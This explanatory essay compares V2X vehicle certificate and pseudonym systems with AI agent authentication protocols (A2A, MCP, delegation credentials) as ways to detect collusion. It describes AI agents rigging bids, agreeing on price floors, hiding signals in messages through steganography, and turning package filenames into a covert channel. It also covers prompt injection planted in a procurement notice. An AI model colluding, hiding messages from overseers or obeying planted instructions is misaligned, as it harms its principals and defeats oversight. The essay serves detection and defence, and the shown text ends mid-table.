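# Authenticating and auditing messages between AI agents to detect collusion: lessons from vehicle networks

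## Signed vehicle messages, AI agents and the problem of collusion

Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is the direct exchange of short radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users to warn drivers of dangers they cannot yet see. Senders sign their messages digitally, and a set of organizations issues credentials, receives reports of suspicious senders and withdraws credentials from those that misbehave. AI agents are software systems, built on language models, that send messages, use tools and act for someone. They too have begun to exchange messages, often with agents that act for someone else. Two or more of them might collude against the people they ought to serve. Judging how far the V2X system would help detect this requires separating the question of whether a message comes from an authorized sender from the question of whether the senders are secretly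 working together.

### One message between two cars

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault et al., 2018) describes the American design. A car broadcasts a *basic safety message* up to ten times a second and signs each message before sending it. The message contains the time, the car's position, speed and recent path, and a few other details.

Suppose a car brakes hard just past a bend. Its next message, perhaps a tenth of a second later, gives its lower speed and new position. The car behind checks the signature, compares the reported position and speed with its own, and warns its driver if the two cars are about to collide. A receiving device ignores any message that lacks a valid certificate, according to the US Department of Transportation's fact sheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*. The 2018 design was for warnings only, so no incoming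 message could apply the brakes by itself. The major risk that Brecht and colleagues report is therefore that drivers who get too many false warnings will switch the system off, causing it to fail because it needs most vehicles to take part.

### Keys, certificates and chains of trust

To make digital signatures, a device generates a pair of numbers called keys. It keeps the *private key* secret, inside secure hardware in the American design, and shares the *public key* freely. The device computes each signature, a short string of digits, from the message and the private key. A receiver then uses the public key to check the signature against the message. The check passes only if the matching private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one digit of the reported speed makes it fail.

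Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that only the holder of a key can produce a signature, but anyone can verify it. Signing doesn't hide a message's contents, and any radio in range can read a basic safety message. Signing works only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one. Brecht and colleagues concede that a large enough quantum computer would break the signature algorithm they chose.

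Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a message that passes the signature check, so the receiver also needs to know that the public key belongs to a device with permission to send such messages. An organization called a *certificate authority* confirms this by signing a *certificate*, which states that a given public key belongs to a holder with certain permissions. In the United States, a device has to pass security tests before it can get certificates.

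A receiver can trust the authority's signature because the authority has its own certificate, signed by a higher authority. At the top is a *root* authority, which signs the certificate of the authority below it. The receiver checks each certificate in this *chain of trust*, from the car's up to the root's. The authority in the middle shields the root from traffic and attacks, and the root stays off the network. No higher authority vouches for the root. In the American design, a small group of "electors" endorses root authorities by signed ballot, and every device trusts the first electors from the start. Like all such chains, this one ultimately rests on a decision made by people. The whole arrangement of keys, certificates, authorities and rules is a *public-key infrastructure* (PKI). The PKI for American vehicles is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). At full size, it would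 issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles, because each vehicle uses many short-lived certificates to avoid being tracked.

An *outsider* has no valid credentials. If someone with a radio transmitter on a bridge reports a pile-up that never happened, the signature check rejects his message. An *insider* has valid credentials but breaks the rules, like a driver who tampers with the unit in his own car so that it reports a traffic jam and clears the road ahead. His message passes every signature check even though it is false. Brecht and colleagues list "authenticated bogus messages" among the attacks that the system has to counter, and their remedy is to detect the misbehaving device and revoke its credentials. They use the terms "insider" and "outsider" for attacks on privacy, where an inside attacker is one who can see the records of how certificates were issued.

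### Agents that act for different principals

With AI agents, bargaining software takes the place of the cars, and each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organization it represents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade press article, describes agents as already negotiating supplier contracts while companies work out how much authority to give them. Procurement involves large sums, with the US federal government alone committing about $793 billion through contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Halvorson's *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (2026).

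When agents from several organizations meet in one marketplace, each organization can inspect only its own agent. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, in which the participants share a set of rules but none of them controls the whole. Agents can also exchange messages when they review each other's work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, while a separate arbiter agent made the final ruling. All 45 worked for the same principal. If they had worked for rival firms, two of them could have agreed to approve each other's findings without checking them.

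Suppose a city buys laptops for its schools through an online procurement platform, and four suppliers bid, each through an AI agent. The agents can also post messages, for instance about delivery dates, that the other bidders and the platform's operator can read. Every bid and message carries a valid signature. Supplier A can profitably fill the order for $90,000, B for $92,000, and C and D for about $110,000. If all four compete, A has to bid below $92,000 to be sure of winning, say $91,500.

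Suppose instead that the agents of A and B have secretly agreed that A will win this contract and B the next. B's agent bids $112,000, A's agent bids $108,000, and A wins. The city pays $16,500 too much, and its files show four signed bids and an award to the lowest. This is *bid rigging*, and it is much older than AI. Halvorson describes the human version similarly: the bids arrive and the paperwork looks compliant, yet the government pays more. Tenders are well suited to bid rigging. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that help colluders, including a small group of actors who meet repeatedly and can watch each other. A and B meet at every tender, and each can tell from the award whether the other kept the agreement.

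### What counts as collusion

*Collusion* is coordination between two or more agents for an end that harms the principals or the system they serve. In the laptop tender, it harms the platform and its buyer and benefits suppliers A and B. Reid and colleagues point out that the organization running a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion, so it has little reason to look for it.

Definitions of collusion differ, which affects what a detector should look for. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call any unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, while noting that the word usually implies secrecy and often lawbreaking. Idowu and colleagues define it as several actors deviating together from the rules to gain at others' expense. Lawyers would also ask about intent, but it is hard to say what a simple trading algorithm intends. Reid and colleagues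 use "collude" only for a pattern of behavior and its effects. The definition adopted above requires neither secrecy nor intent in the human sense, because the city loses money either way.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that collusion also requires the agents to communicate, if only by observing one another's past actions, and that without communication they are merely coordinating. Whether they are right depends on the form of collusion. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes three forms by where the evidence would lie: in the words of the messages, in a private channel, or in shared incentives with neutral messages.

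In *open collusion*, agents state their agreement in messages that an overseer could read. For example, A's agent writes to B's agent that it will take the laptops and leave the monitors. Anthropic saw this in a pricing game in which three to eight selling agents, each told to maximize its own profit, could talk on a private back-channel. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors, and anyone who opened the log could read the agreement in plain English. The difficulty for an overseer is knowing that the channel exists. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently but used filenames in a package manager as a message board.

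*Collusion through a private channel* can take place in full view if two agents hide instructions in innocent-looking messages, using a convention that nobody else knows. In the market that Denamganaï simulated, one seller began a remark with the letter S to tell its partner to hold its price, and with L to tell it to lower the price. The other sellers saw only small talk about the market. On the procurement platform, "Shipping looks slow this month" could mean that B should stand aside. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal account of it as a means of collusion between AI agents. Reid and colleagues mention bid amounts and timing as other places to hide a message, so the last two digits of a price could carry the same instruction.

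*Collusion through shared incentives* involves no message that would reveal it. In the classic case, which economists call tacit collusion, each seller notices that rivals match every price cut, concludes that cutting is unprofitable, and stops. When Anthropic removed every direct channel from its pricing game, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Something similar has probably happened outside the laboratory, with algorithms simpler than language models. After filling stations in Germany adopted pricing software, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%, according to figures cited by Hammond and colleagues. Reid and colleagues give about 36% for markets with two or three competitors. Both cases meet the requirement of Rose and colleagues, since the sellers could see each other's prices.

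*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which two firms build bidding agents on the same language model. The agents exchange nothing and need not see each other's bids, but their bids tend to rise and fall together because they process the same public information in the same way. If two bidders each draw a bid uniformly between 0 and 1 and the highest bid wins, the winning bid averages 2/3 when the draws are independent and 1/2 when the bids are always identical. The seller loses the difference, although the distribution of each bidder's own bids is the same in both cases. In procurement, where the lowest bid wins, identical bids raise the average price the buyer pays from 1/3 to 1/2.

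The effect is real but small. Xu and colleagues had twenty models bid, each under three different prompts, and removed from the bids whatever the public features of each order could explain. The remaining variation correlated at 0.053 between two agents on the same model and at 0.0001 between agents on different models, so even agents on the same model were far from bidding alike. This is also a borderline case of collusion. It doesn't meet the test of Rose and colleagues because nothing passes between the agents, and it is doubtful that two agents that merely resemble each other are coordinating for any end. However, the buyer's loss would be of the same kind, and a search for an incriminating message would be just as fruitless.

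### Cooperation, faults and lone liars

Most agents that work together are doing what their principals want. The 45 agents in the security experiment shared tools and checked each other's work, and those running on the stronger of two models found 266 flaws. Suppliers A and B could lawfully offer the city a joint bid, with A delivering the laptops and B maintaining them, if the platform's rules allow it and the city knows. The messages behind a joint bid might look much like those behind a rigged one. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and list it as an open problem. They explain that where harmful coordination begins depends on context, and that a system that punishes all coordination would also deter useful coordination.

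A fault can cause harm even though nobody has conspired. A car with a broken sensor may report the wrong position for weeks. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent that checks its spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. During the negotiation, the principal cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent closes the deal above the new limit, and the principal loses money.

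An agent can deceive without help from other agents. It may claim to have finished a job that it has not finished, or overstate its need for a shared resource. In the laptop tender, supplier C's agent might promise stock that C does not have. This most closely resembles the case of the driver who invents a traffic jam, because one sender with valid credentials makes a false statement that someone can check, here by counting the laptops.

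V2X was built to deal with that kind of insider. A false position report conflicts with other evidence, such as a radar reading, the laws of motion or the messages of other cars, and an investigation can start from that conflict. The rigged tender contains no such conflict. B's bid of $112,000 is a genuine offer that B would honor if the city accepted it, and a remark about slow shipping may well be true. Some human procurement systems try to make colluding firms lie explicitly by requiring every firm to attest that it did not consult its competitors, which at least makes a later prosecution easier. A colluding agent would sign that attestation too, and the signature would verify. If the agents colluded only through shared incentives, the attestation would even be true. This leaves the question of what signatures, misbehavior reports and revocation can contribute when every sender is authorized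 and no message is false.

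## Authentication: what a valid signature proves

A valid signature is only the start of an argument for trusting a message. For a car that receives a warning, the whole argument has four premises:

1. The private key that matches the certificate signed this message.
2. Only the certified device holds that key.
3. The device was entitled to its certificate and to the permissions written into it.
4. The device reports truthfully.

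Cryptography secures the first premise almost by itself. The second depends on hardware and the people who maintain it. The third depends on the organizations that issue certificates, because a certificate authority's signature shows that it approved the device, but not that it was right to do so.

No signature guarantees the fourth premise, which is the one an insider breaks. *VEHIGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues), a study of software that detects false vehicle messages, gives an example in which a car drives straight ahead while its messages report the heading and turn rate of a merging car. The false messages cause a car alongside to warn its driver of a collision that isn't coming.

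### How a vehicle gets its certificate

The American system deals with the third premise when it enrolls a new device. In the example Brecht and colleagues give, the device sends its type and a public key to a configuration manager, over a special channel in a secure environment. The manager checks with a certification service that this type of device is eligible, then forwards the request to a certificate authority, which issues an *enrollment certificate*. The device uses this certificate, which the designers compare to a passport, to request the short-lived pseudonym certificates with which it signs messages on the road.

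The certification service approves types of device and does not examine each unit, so the configuration manager needs reliable information about what it is enrolling. If a factory passed off an untested unit as an approved model, the unit would get a valid certificate without qualifying for one.

The second premise relies on the secure hardware that holds the private key. Brecht and colleagues leave the security of the rest of the car's onboard computer outside their design. Secure hardware can stop a thief from copying the key, but it can't check whether the position it receives from the car's software is the real one. A driver who tampers with that software can therefore get false positions signed without stealing the key.

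Permissions are codes that stand for types of application, such as collision warnings. Both the certificate and the message contain the codes, so a receiver can compare them, and a private car can't pass itself off as a traffic light. This works because the designers could list the uses in advance. They analyzed 119 applications and found that five types of certificate covered them all.

One attack would undermine the link between a message and these permissions. Mallory could copy Alice's public key, which is no secret, and obtain a certificate for it in her own name. She couldn't sign new messages without Alice's private key, but she could take a message that Alice has signed and replace Alice's certificate with her own. The signature would still match the public key, so the message would appear to come from Mallory.

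To prevent this *misbinding*, the sender computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the message and the certificate together, and signs the hash. If anyone swaps the certificate, the hash changes and the signature check fails. The designers also considered requiring every applicant to prove that it holds the private key. They decided against it, partly because a device with two legitimate certificates for one key would still be exposed, and partly because receivers would have to rely on the authority to enforce the rule. In their view, misbinding does little harm to basic safety messages but could do more in other applications.

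### What agents present instead

AI agents have several partial equivalents of the vehicle certificate, most borrowed from the web, and each authenticates something different.

Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. In August 2026 the protocol was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Version 1.0.0 appeared in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents.

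An agent that uses A2A publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that lists its skills, its network address and the credentials it requires from callers. The publisher can sign the card, and the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how. Software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs these bytes, and a client checks the signature with the publisher's public key. This protects against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the network address so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Ghumare adds that the signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't settle identity, so the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key.

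The signature covers the card, not the messages that follow. A2A's specification relies on ordinary web security to identify the sender. The client checks the server's TLS certificate, the kind that secures a web page, and attaches a credential to every request. The messages carry no information about who sent them, according to A2A's guide for enterprises. So the procurement platform in the laptop tender would know whose credential arrived with each message, but a saved message would not prove this to a court or a rival bidder. A saved vehicle message could, because it includes a signature and certificate.

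The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. The July 28 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and bases it on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a person's accounts. When an agent's software first contacts a protected server, the server rejects the request and directs the software to an authorization server. Usually, a user then approves the access in a browser, and the authorization server issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the software attaches to every later request. Each token is valid for only one server, and other servers must reject it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that the July revision made the relationships among these components easier to verify without introducing new concepts. For instance, the agent's software now has to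 check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes the server's name.

The token proves that access was granted, usually from someone's account. None of these steps identifies the model that composes the requests. MCP also uses *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can attach a stolen token to his own message. This is the reverse of misbinding, in which Mallory attached her own certificate to Alice's message.

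*Mutual TLS* narrows that gap. When the connection opens, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The server can then verify that the client holds a specific key, according to the documentation of `certified`, a tool that adds mutual TLS to A2A. A related method checks the properties of a running program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) consider this second method the most mature option for authentication, but note that it "authenticates the container and not the content".

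A *decentralized identifier* is a name that its owner creates without a central provider and that others can use to look up a public key. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents such identifiers and records them on a blockchain. By itself, the identifier shows only that the same key holder has returned. Proving anything more about the holder requires a *verifiable credential*, which is a statement about the holder signed by an issuer. AGNTCY puts the whole Agent Card in such a credential. Verifying the credential establishes where the card came from, but the verifier must still decide whether to trust the issuer, and no issuer is generally trusted for agents.

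*Delegation credentials* trace an agent's authority back to its principal. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes recording each delegation step from the original user to the current agent. Each record lists the parties, the time and the permissions granted, and nobody can pass on more permissions than they hold. A receiver checks that the recipient in each step is the delegator in the next. The proposal also requires the credential to identify the model, its provider and the running instance. But the issuer simply states the model's name, and the proposal recommends supporting technical evidence without requiring it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard for verifying multi-step delegation chains is in use yet.

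In the laptop tender, these credentials would tell the platform the following:

| Credential | What it authenticates | What the platform would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | The publisher of a description | Supplier A published this description of its agent |
| TLS certificate | A server | This is the server at supplier A's web address |
| OAuth token | A grant from an account | Someone with an account at A approved this access |
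| Mutual TLS | The key holder at each end of a connection | The other end holds A's key |
| Certificate for a running program | A running instance | This bid came from an approved program on A's systems |
| Decentralized identifier with a credential | A key holder, plus whatever the issuer vouches for | The same agent as last month, which the issuer describes as A's |
| Delegation credential | A principal and a chain of authority | A's sales manager authorized this agent to bid |

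### The four premises applied to agents

The first premise holds for any agents that sign their messages. The second is weaker for agents than for cars. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities. Others run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on human employees' credentials. If five agents share a key, a valid credential shows only that one of the five sent the message.

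The third premise raises a problem that vehicles don't have. A vehicle message carries a code that the receiver can compare with the certificate. AGNTCY points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill or operation the sender is requesting, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. Suppose the procurement platform allowed bidding agents to discuss delivery dates but not prices. It would have no code to check, so a person or program would have to read "Shipping looks slow this month" and decide whether it was about delivery or prices. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares its operation. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may do, because otherwise an agent could claim authority it lacks. A colluding agent would declare a delivery inquiry, so the platform would still have to read the text.

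Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission, and the request can pass up a chain of agents to a person. However, the protocol doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. An agency that bought laptops this way would have to settle those points with its software supplier.

An authenticated agent can make false claims about itself, just as an authenticated car can report a false position. Xu, Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent could attract most of the available tasks by advertising capabilities on its Agent Card, without breaking authentication.

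An agent, unlike a car, may be truthful and still not deserve trust. A basic safety message is a report, so the car behind can rely on it if it is accurate. Supplier B's bid was a genuine offer even though the tender was rigged, so the city also needs to know whether B chose its price independently. The argument for trusting a bid therefore needs a fifth premise, that the agent is acting for its own principal and within the rules of the tender. No credential in the table supports that premise.

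### Planted instructions, shared models and a human at the keyboard

Suppose a stranger posts a delivery notice on the platform and hides an instruction in it telling AI agents to bid no lower than $108,000. Supplier A's agent reads the notice, obeys, and signs a bid of $108,000. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. The agent signed with a key that only it holds, and A was entitled to bid. The bid isn't false either, since A will deliver at that price. The platform would be right to attribute the bid to A but wrong to infer that A wanted to bid that amount.

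A car has a similar weakness, because it will sign the wrong position if someone feeds it false satellite signals. Another car's radar may contradict that position, but only A knows what it told its agent to do.

The agent may not be able to separate the two sets of instructions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) observes that tool definitions and a user's context are both sequences of tokens inside a language model and cannot be told apart. The same is true of a principal's orders and a stranger's text. In the attack records that Zhou used, planted content succeeded in every trial against undefended agents. Signing the content would be of limited help. Ghumare describes Agent Cards with instructions planted in their descriptions, and a valid signature on such a card would prove only who published it, though that might help an investigator identify the source.

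The stranger could also send B's agent the same notice. Both agents would then keep their prices up and the city would pay more, although A and B had never agreed to anything. It is debatable whether that is collusion by the agents or an attack on them, but the valid signatures on both bids would implicate the two suppliers rather than the person responsible.

The second case involves no attacker. Suppliers A and B rent the same model from the same company. Authentication works perfectly, with two keys, two accounts and two principals. Otsuka and colleagues would count two identities at the level of the running programs but one at the level of the model, because both agents run on the same trained weights. Which count matters depends on what the city wants to know. Two bidders can be held responsible for delivering the laptops, but the city may have received slightly fewer than two independent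 judgments about the price, because bids from the same model are slightly correlated.

A platform could ask bidders to disclose their models, using a credential like Nagabhushanaradhya's. Suppliers might object that this reveals too much about how they work. Zhou raises the same concern about certificates that list an agent's tools, and proposes a type of signature that lets an agent prove selected facts from its certificate while hiding the rest. A bidder could then disclose its model and keep its tools private. The disclosure would mainly be useful as background, because honest firms will often choose the same popular model.

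In the third case, a sales manager at supplier B opens the agent's console and types a message to A's agent, offering not to compete this time. The message comes from B's account and the software signs it with the agent's key, so every credential is again correct. But the signature doesn't prove that the agent wrote the message. An investigator who assumed it did might test B's agent in simulated tenders, find no sign of collusion, and never look at the manager.

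A text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a language model's output, might help to distinguish the agent's messages from a human's. Xu, Liu and colleagues' AgentDID system uses a kind that anyone can check for with public information. If the agent's messages normally carry the watermark and one doesn't, a human may have typed it. But a price or a six-word remark is too short to hold much of a pattern, and the manager could ask the agent to reword his offer. The message would then carry the watermark even though the offer was his. The opposite confusion arises whenever an organization lets its agents use employees' credentials, because the agents' actions are then recorded as the employees'.

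### Binding a credential to a model and its tools

Some of these gaps exist because a credential usually identifies a key or an account, not the software behind it. An agent certified to write and test code might install a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials would stay valid even though it could now do things nobody had approved. Zhou calls this *silent capability escalation* and proposes certificates that become invalid when it happens.

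The certificate names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tools, computed from a list of every tool with its version, its permissions and a hash of its code. Whenever the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access unless the two match. The hash changes if the agent gains a browser, or if a tool is replaced with a malicious one of the same name and version. The basic version of the whole check takes about 97 microseconds, which is fast enough to be practical.

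For tools whose code is secret, however, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and request format). The owner could change what such a tool does without changing the description, and the certificate would remain valid. This is a serious gap because many commercial agents depend on other companies' online services.

Otsuka and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs because it chooses its words partly at random and because the surrounding context shifts. A credential that verifies what an agent is therefore can't guarantee what it will do. This also weakens the comparison with vehicles. Approving a type of radio unit is informative because units of that type should behave alike, whereas two agents with identical models and tools may behave differently.

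Zhou separates what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. A certificate can cover the agent's tools, which determine what it can do, because they rarely change. Zhou deliberately leaves out of the hash the conversations and memories that shape the agent's choices, because they change constantly. This division is reasonable, but it means that neither a planted instruction nor an agreement with another bidder would affect the certificate.

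The certificate alone doesn't show that the named model is the one actually running. Zhou offers two main ways to check this. Special hardware can produce a signed statement about the software it is executing, or a verifier can replay the recorded inputs through the declared model and compare the outputs. Replay works better for some models than for others. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that repeatability differed by a factor of 5.8. In a chain of agents, one agent whose work can't be verified also invalidates the verification of every agent that depends on it.

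Replay provides a statistical guarantee, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that a supplier secretly swaps in another model, and that its answers differ noticeably from the declared model's in a share ε of cases. If the verifier picks *n* cases at random, the swap escapes notice with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The values of ε for which this probability is still at least α satisfy

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

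which is the bound that Zhou gives. With α at 5%, ten passed checks leave room for differences in up to 26% of cases, and a hundred passed checks in up to 3%. A supplier that used a different model in one tender out of fifty would fit within that 3%. The real margin is wider, because the verifier has to tolerate some of the variation that an honest model produces.

A successful replay shows that the declared model produced the output. If supplier A's agent decided to collude because of what it had read, an accurate replay would reproduce the decision and the check would pass. AgentDID instead requires an agent to provide evidence of its current state, such as its context and workload, at the moment of contact. This can catch an agent that claims to be available when it isn't. To detect an agreement to rig bids, someone would have to recognize it in the context, which takes judgment that authentication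 doesn't provide.

Credentials can prevent one kind of collusion, in which two agents with low-level permissions might try to combine them to reach something that neither may open alone. Zhou's design blocks this by evaluating each agent's certificate separately. The bidders in the laptop tender don't need to combine permissions. To rig it, they only have to read and send messages and submit bids, which the platform must allow every honest bidder to do.

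## Linking many identities to one actor

A car approaching a bend receives five warnings of a traffic jam, each signed under a different valid certificate. The jam is probably real if five cars sent the warnings, but if one tampered unit sent them all, they deserve no more weight than a single false report. Checking each signature separately can't show which happened, so someone has to find out whether the certificates belong to the same device.

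When one actor poses as many, security researchers call it a *Sybil attack*. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a paper on market design, defines an identity as a Sybil if some other identity has the same owner, and this definition also fits cars. Someone investigating the five warnings needs to know whether the identities that sent them share an owner, but not who that owner is. The American vehicle system relies on this distinction.

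### Why one car has twenty certificates

The system deliberately makes linking difficult. Most private cars have one registered owner, so a car that always used the same certificate would reveal its owner's movements to anyone with radio receivers at a few junctions. Brecht and colleagues therefore want it to be hard for eavesdroppers in two distant places to tell whether they heard the same vehicle. But someone who receives every message can follow the car along its reported path whatever certificates it uses, and the physical quirks of its radio transmitter may also identify it.

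A *pseudonym certificate* proves that a vehicle is authorized without naming it, and the car switches certificates every five minutes or so. In an early field trial, each certificate was valid for a single five-minute period. A car would therefore need 105,120 certificates a year, or over 300,000 if it might go three years without a good connection. Storing so many would have cost too much, and more than 95% would have expired unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. The designers instead recommend at least 20 certificates for each week, all valid for the whole week, with a supply covering one to three years. At 20 a week, a car needs about 1,040 a year.

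The figure of 20 certificates a week assumes two hours of driving a day, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Technical Primer* (2019). If the car changes certificates every five minutes, it uses each one about eight times a week. An eavesdropper can link those repeated uses, but only within that week. New York's pilot included taxis that drove an average of 12 hours a day, so the city negotiated 60 certificates a week. It also found a flaw in the industry standard, which let a car keep its certificate while it stayed within a straight-line distance of two kilometers from where it last changed certificates. A taxi circling the same district might never have had to change. The New York team required a change after two kilometers of driving or five minutes, whichever came first.

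This way of protecting privacy lets anyone who takes over one device pose as 20 vehicles at once, or 60 if the device is in a New York taxi. The attacker could also file misbehavior reports under each name. Brecht and colleagues knowingly accepted this risk to avoid wasting so many certificates. By the definition above, every honest car also holds Sybil identities, and the attack is using several at once as if they were different cars. The number stays at 20 because the *registration authority*, which handles requests for certificates, will not give a device two sets for the same week.

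### Butterfly keys

The registration authority can identify the device requesting pseudonym certificates because the device signs its request with its enrollment certificate. A separate certificate authority makes the pseudonym certificates. If the registration authority could recognize the finished certificates, it could track the car on the road. *Butterfly key expansion* prevents this and spares the car from generating and uploading thousands of public keys.

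The method uses an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Everyone knows a starting point G. Multiplying G by a secret whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The procedure, as Brecht and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. The car chooses a secret number a and sends the registration authority the point A = aG, together with a function f that turns a counter n into a random-looking number.
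2. For each n, the registration authority computes a public key, Bₙ = A + f(n)G. The car can compute the matching private key, bₙ = a + f(n), but the registration authority can't because it doesn't know a.
3. The registration authority splits the batch into single requests, shuffles them with those of other cars, and sends them to the certificate authority. The trial version shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.
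4. The certificate authority picks a random number cₙ for each request and puts the key Bₙ + cₙG in the certificate. It encrypts the certificate and cₙ so that only the car can read them, and returns them through the registration authority.
5. The car decrypts them and uses bₙ + cₙ as its private key.

Suppose a = 7, f(1) = 5 and f(2) = 11. The registration authority computes the keys 12G and 18G and knows that they belong to one car. The certificate authority adds 4G to the first and 9G to the second, so the certificates contain 16G and 27G. If the registration authority later receives a message signed under 16G, it can't connect that key with 12G, because it never learned the 4. The certificate authority knows that 12G became 16G, but it received 12G and 18G among thousands of shuffled requests and can't tell that they came from the same car. With such small numbers anyone could try every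 possibility, but the real numbers have nearly 80 digits.

The car also supplies a second starting key for encryption, which the registration authority expands in the same way. Without this expansion, the certificate authority would encrypt all of one car's certificates with the same key and could use that key to group them.

Brecht and colleagues prove that the private keys are safe if the elliptic-curve problem is hard. Suppose an attacker could find one private key from a batch of q butterfly public keys. To find the secret number behind any point A, the attacker could make q keys by adding a different random multiple of G to A each time, record the multipliers, and apply the method to those keys. It would return the secret number plus one of the multipliers. Subtracting a multiplier chosen at random would then give the secret number with probability 1/q, which is often enough to solve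 the problem.

This proof shows that nobody can forge the car's signatures, but it doesn't rule out linking the car's certificates. The master's thesis *Formal Security Verification of a Standard Protocol for V2X Communications* (Barbera, 2025) tried to prove the privacy property with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for possible attacks. Tamarin confirmed that the secret seeds stay secret, but it ran out of memory before it reached a result on pseudonymity. The case for unlinkability still depends largely on the designers' step-by-step reasoning, which is plausible but less rigorous than a formal proof.

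### Linkage values

With butterfly keys alone, no authority could tell which certificates belong together, even with a good reason to. Each pseudonym certificate therefore contains a *linkage value*, a number that looks random but that several authorities can together use to connect the certificate to the car's others. Two *linkage authorities* each supply half of the information.

For each car, linkage authority x (where x is 1 or 2) chooses a random starting seed, lsₓ(0). It derives the seed for week i from the seed for the week before:

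lsₓ(i) = H(idₓ ‖ lsₓ(i − 1))

Here idₓ is the authority's own identifier, ‖ joins two strings of bits, and H is a hash function with its output cut to 16 bytes. Anyone who has this week's seed can compute next week's but not last week's. As a simplified example, suppose each new seed is the last two digits of the old seed's square. Starting from 27, the next seeds are 29, 41 and 81. Someone who has 29 can compute 41, but can only narrow the previous seed to four candidates (23, 27, 73 and 77). With a real hash, finding even one candidate is infeasible. A revocation list can therefore expose a car's future certificates without exposing its past journeys.

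The authority then computes a *pre-linkage value* for certificate j of that week:

plvₓ(i, j) = E(lsₓ(i), idₓ ‖ j) ⊕ (idₓ ‖ j), cut to 9 bytes

E(k, m) means the message m encrypted with the key k. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The linkage authorities encrypt their pre-linkage values for the certificate authority, so the registration authority can pass them on without reading them. The certificate authority combines the two halves and puts the result in the certificate:

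lv(i, j) = plv₁(i, j) ⊕ plv₂(i, j)

With four bits in place of nine bytes, two certificates for the same car might look like this:

| | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value from linkage authority 1 | 1011 | 0110 |
| Value from linkage authority 2 | 0111 | 1000 |
| Linkage value in the certificate | 1100 | 1110 |

An eavesdropper sees 1100 and 1110, which have no visible connection. Linkage authority 1 knows that 1011 and 0110 belong to one car, but it can't find that car on the road because 1011 could produce any of the sixteen possible linkage values, depending on the other half.

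Two cars could receive the same linkage value by chance, and a car that did nothing wrong might then be mistaken for one whose credentials were revoked. Brecht and colleagues estimate that two of 250 million cars would share a value about once a year. They expect a match with a revoked car, the only kind that would matter, less than once a century.

### Who must cooperate

Suppose the misbehavior authority, which investigates reports, suspects that two of the five traffic-jam warnings came from one device. It sends a signed request to the certificate authority, which looks up the encrypted pre-linkage values behind the two certificates. The misbehavior authority takes these values to one of the linkage authorities and asks whether they point to the same device. The linkage authority only needs to answer "same device" or "different device". The misbehavior authority then knows whether π(i)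 = π(j), but not whose car is involved.

Stronger measures require other combinations of authorities:

| Task | Who must cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link two certificates | Misbehavior authority, certificate authority, one linkage authority | "Same device" or "different device" |
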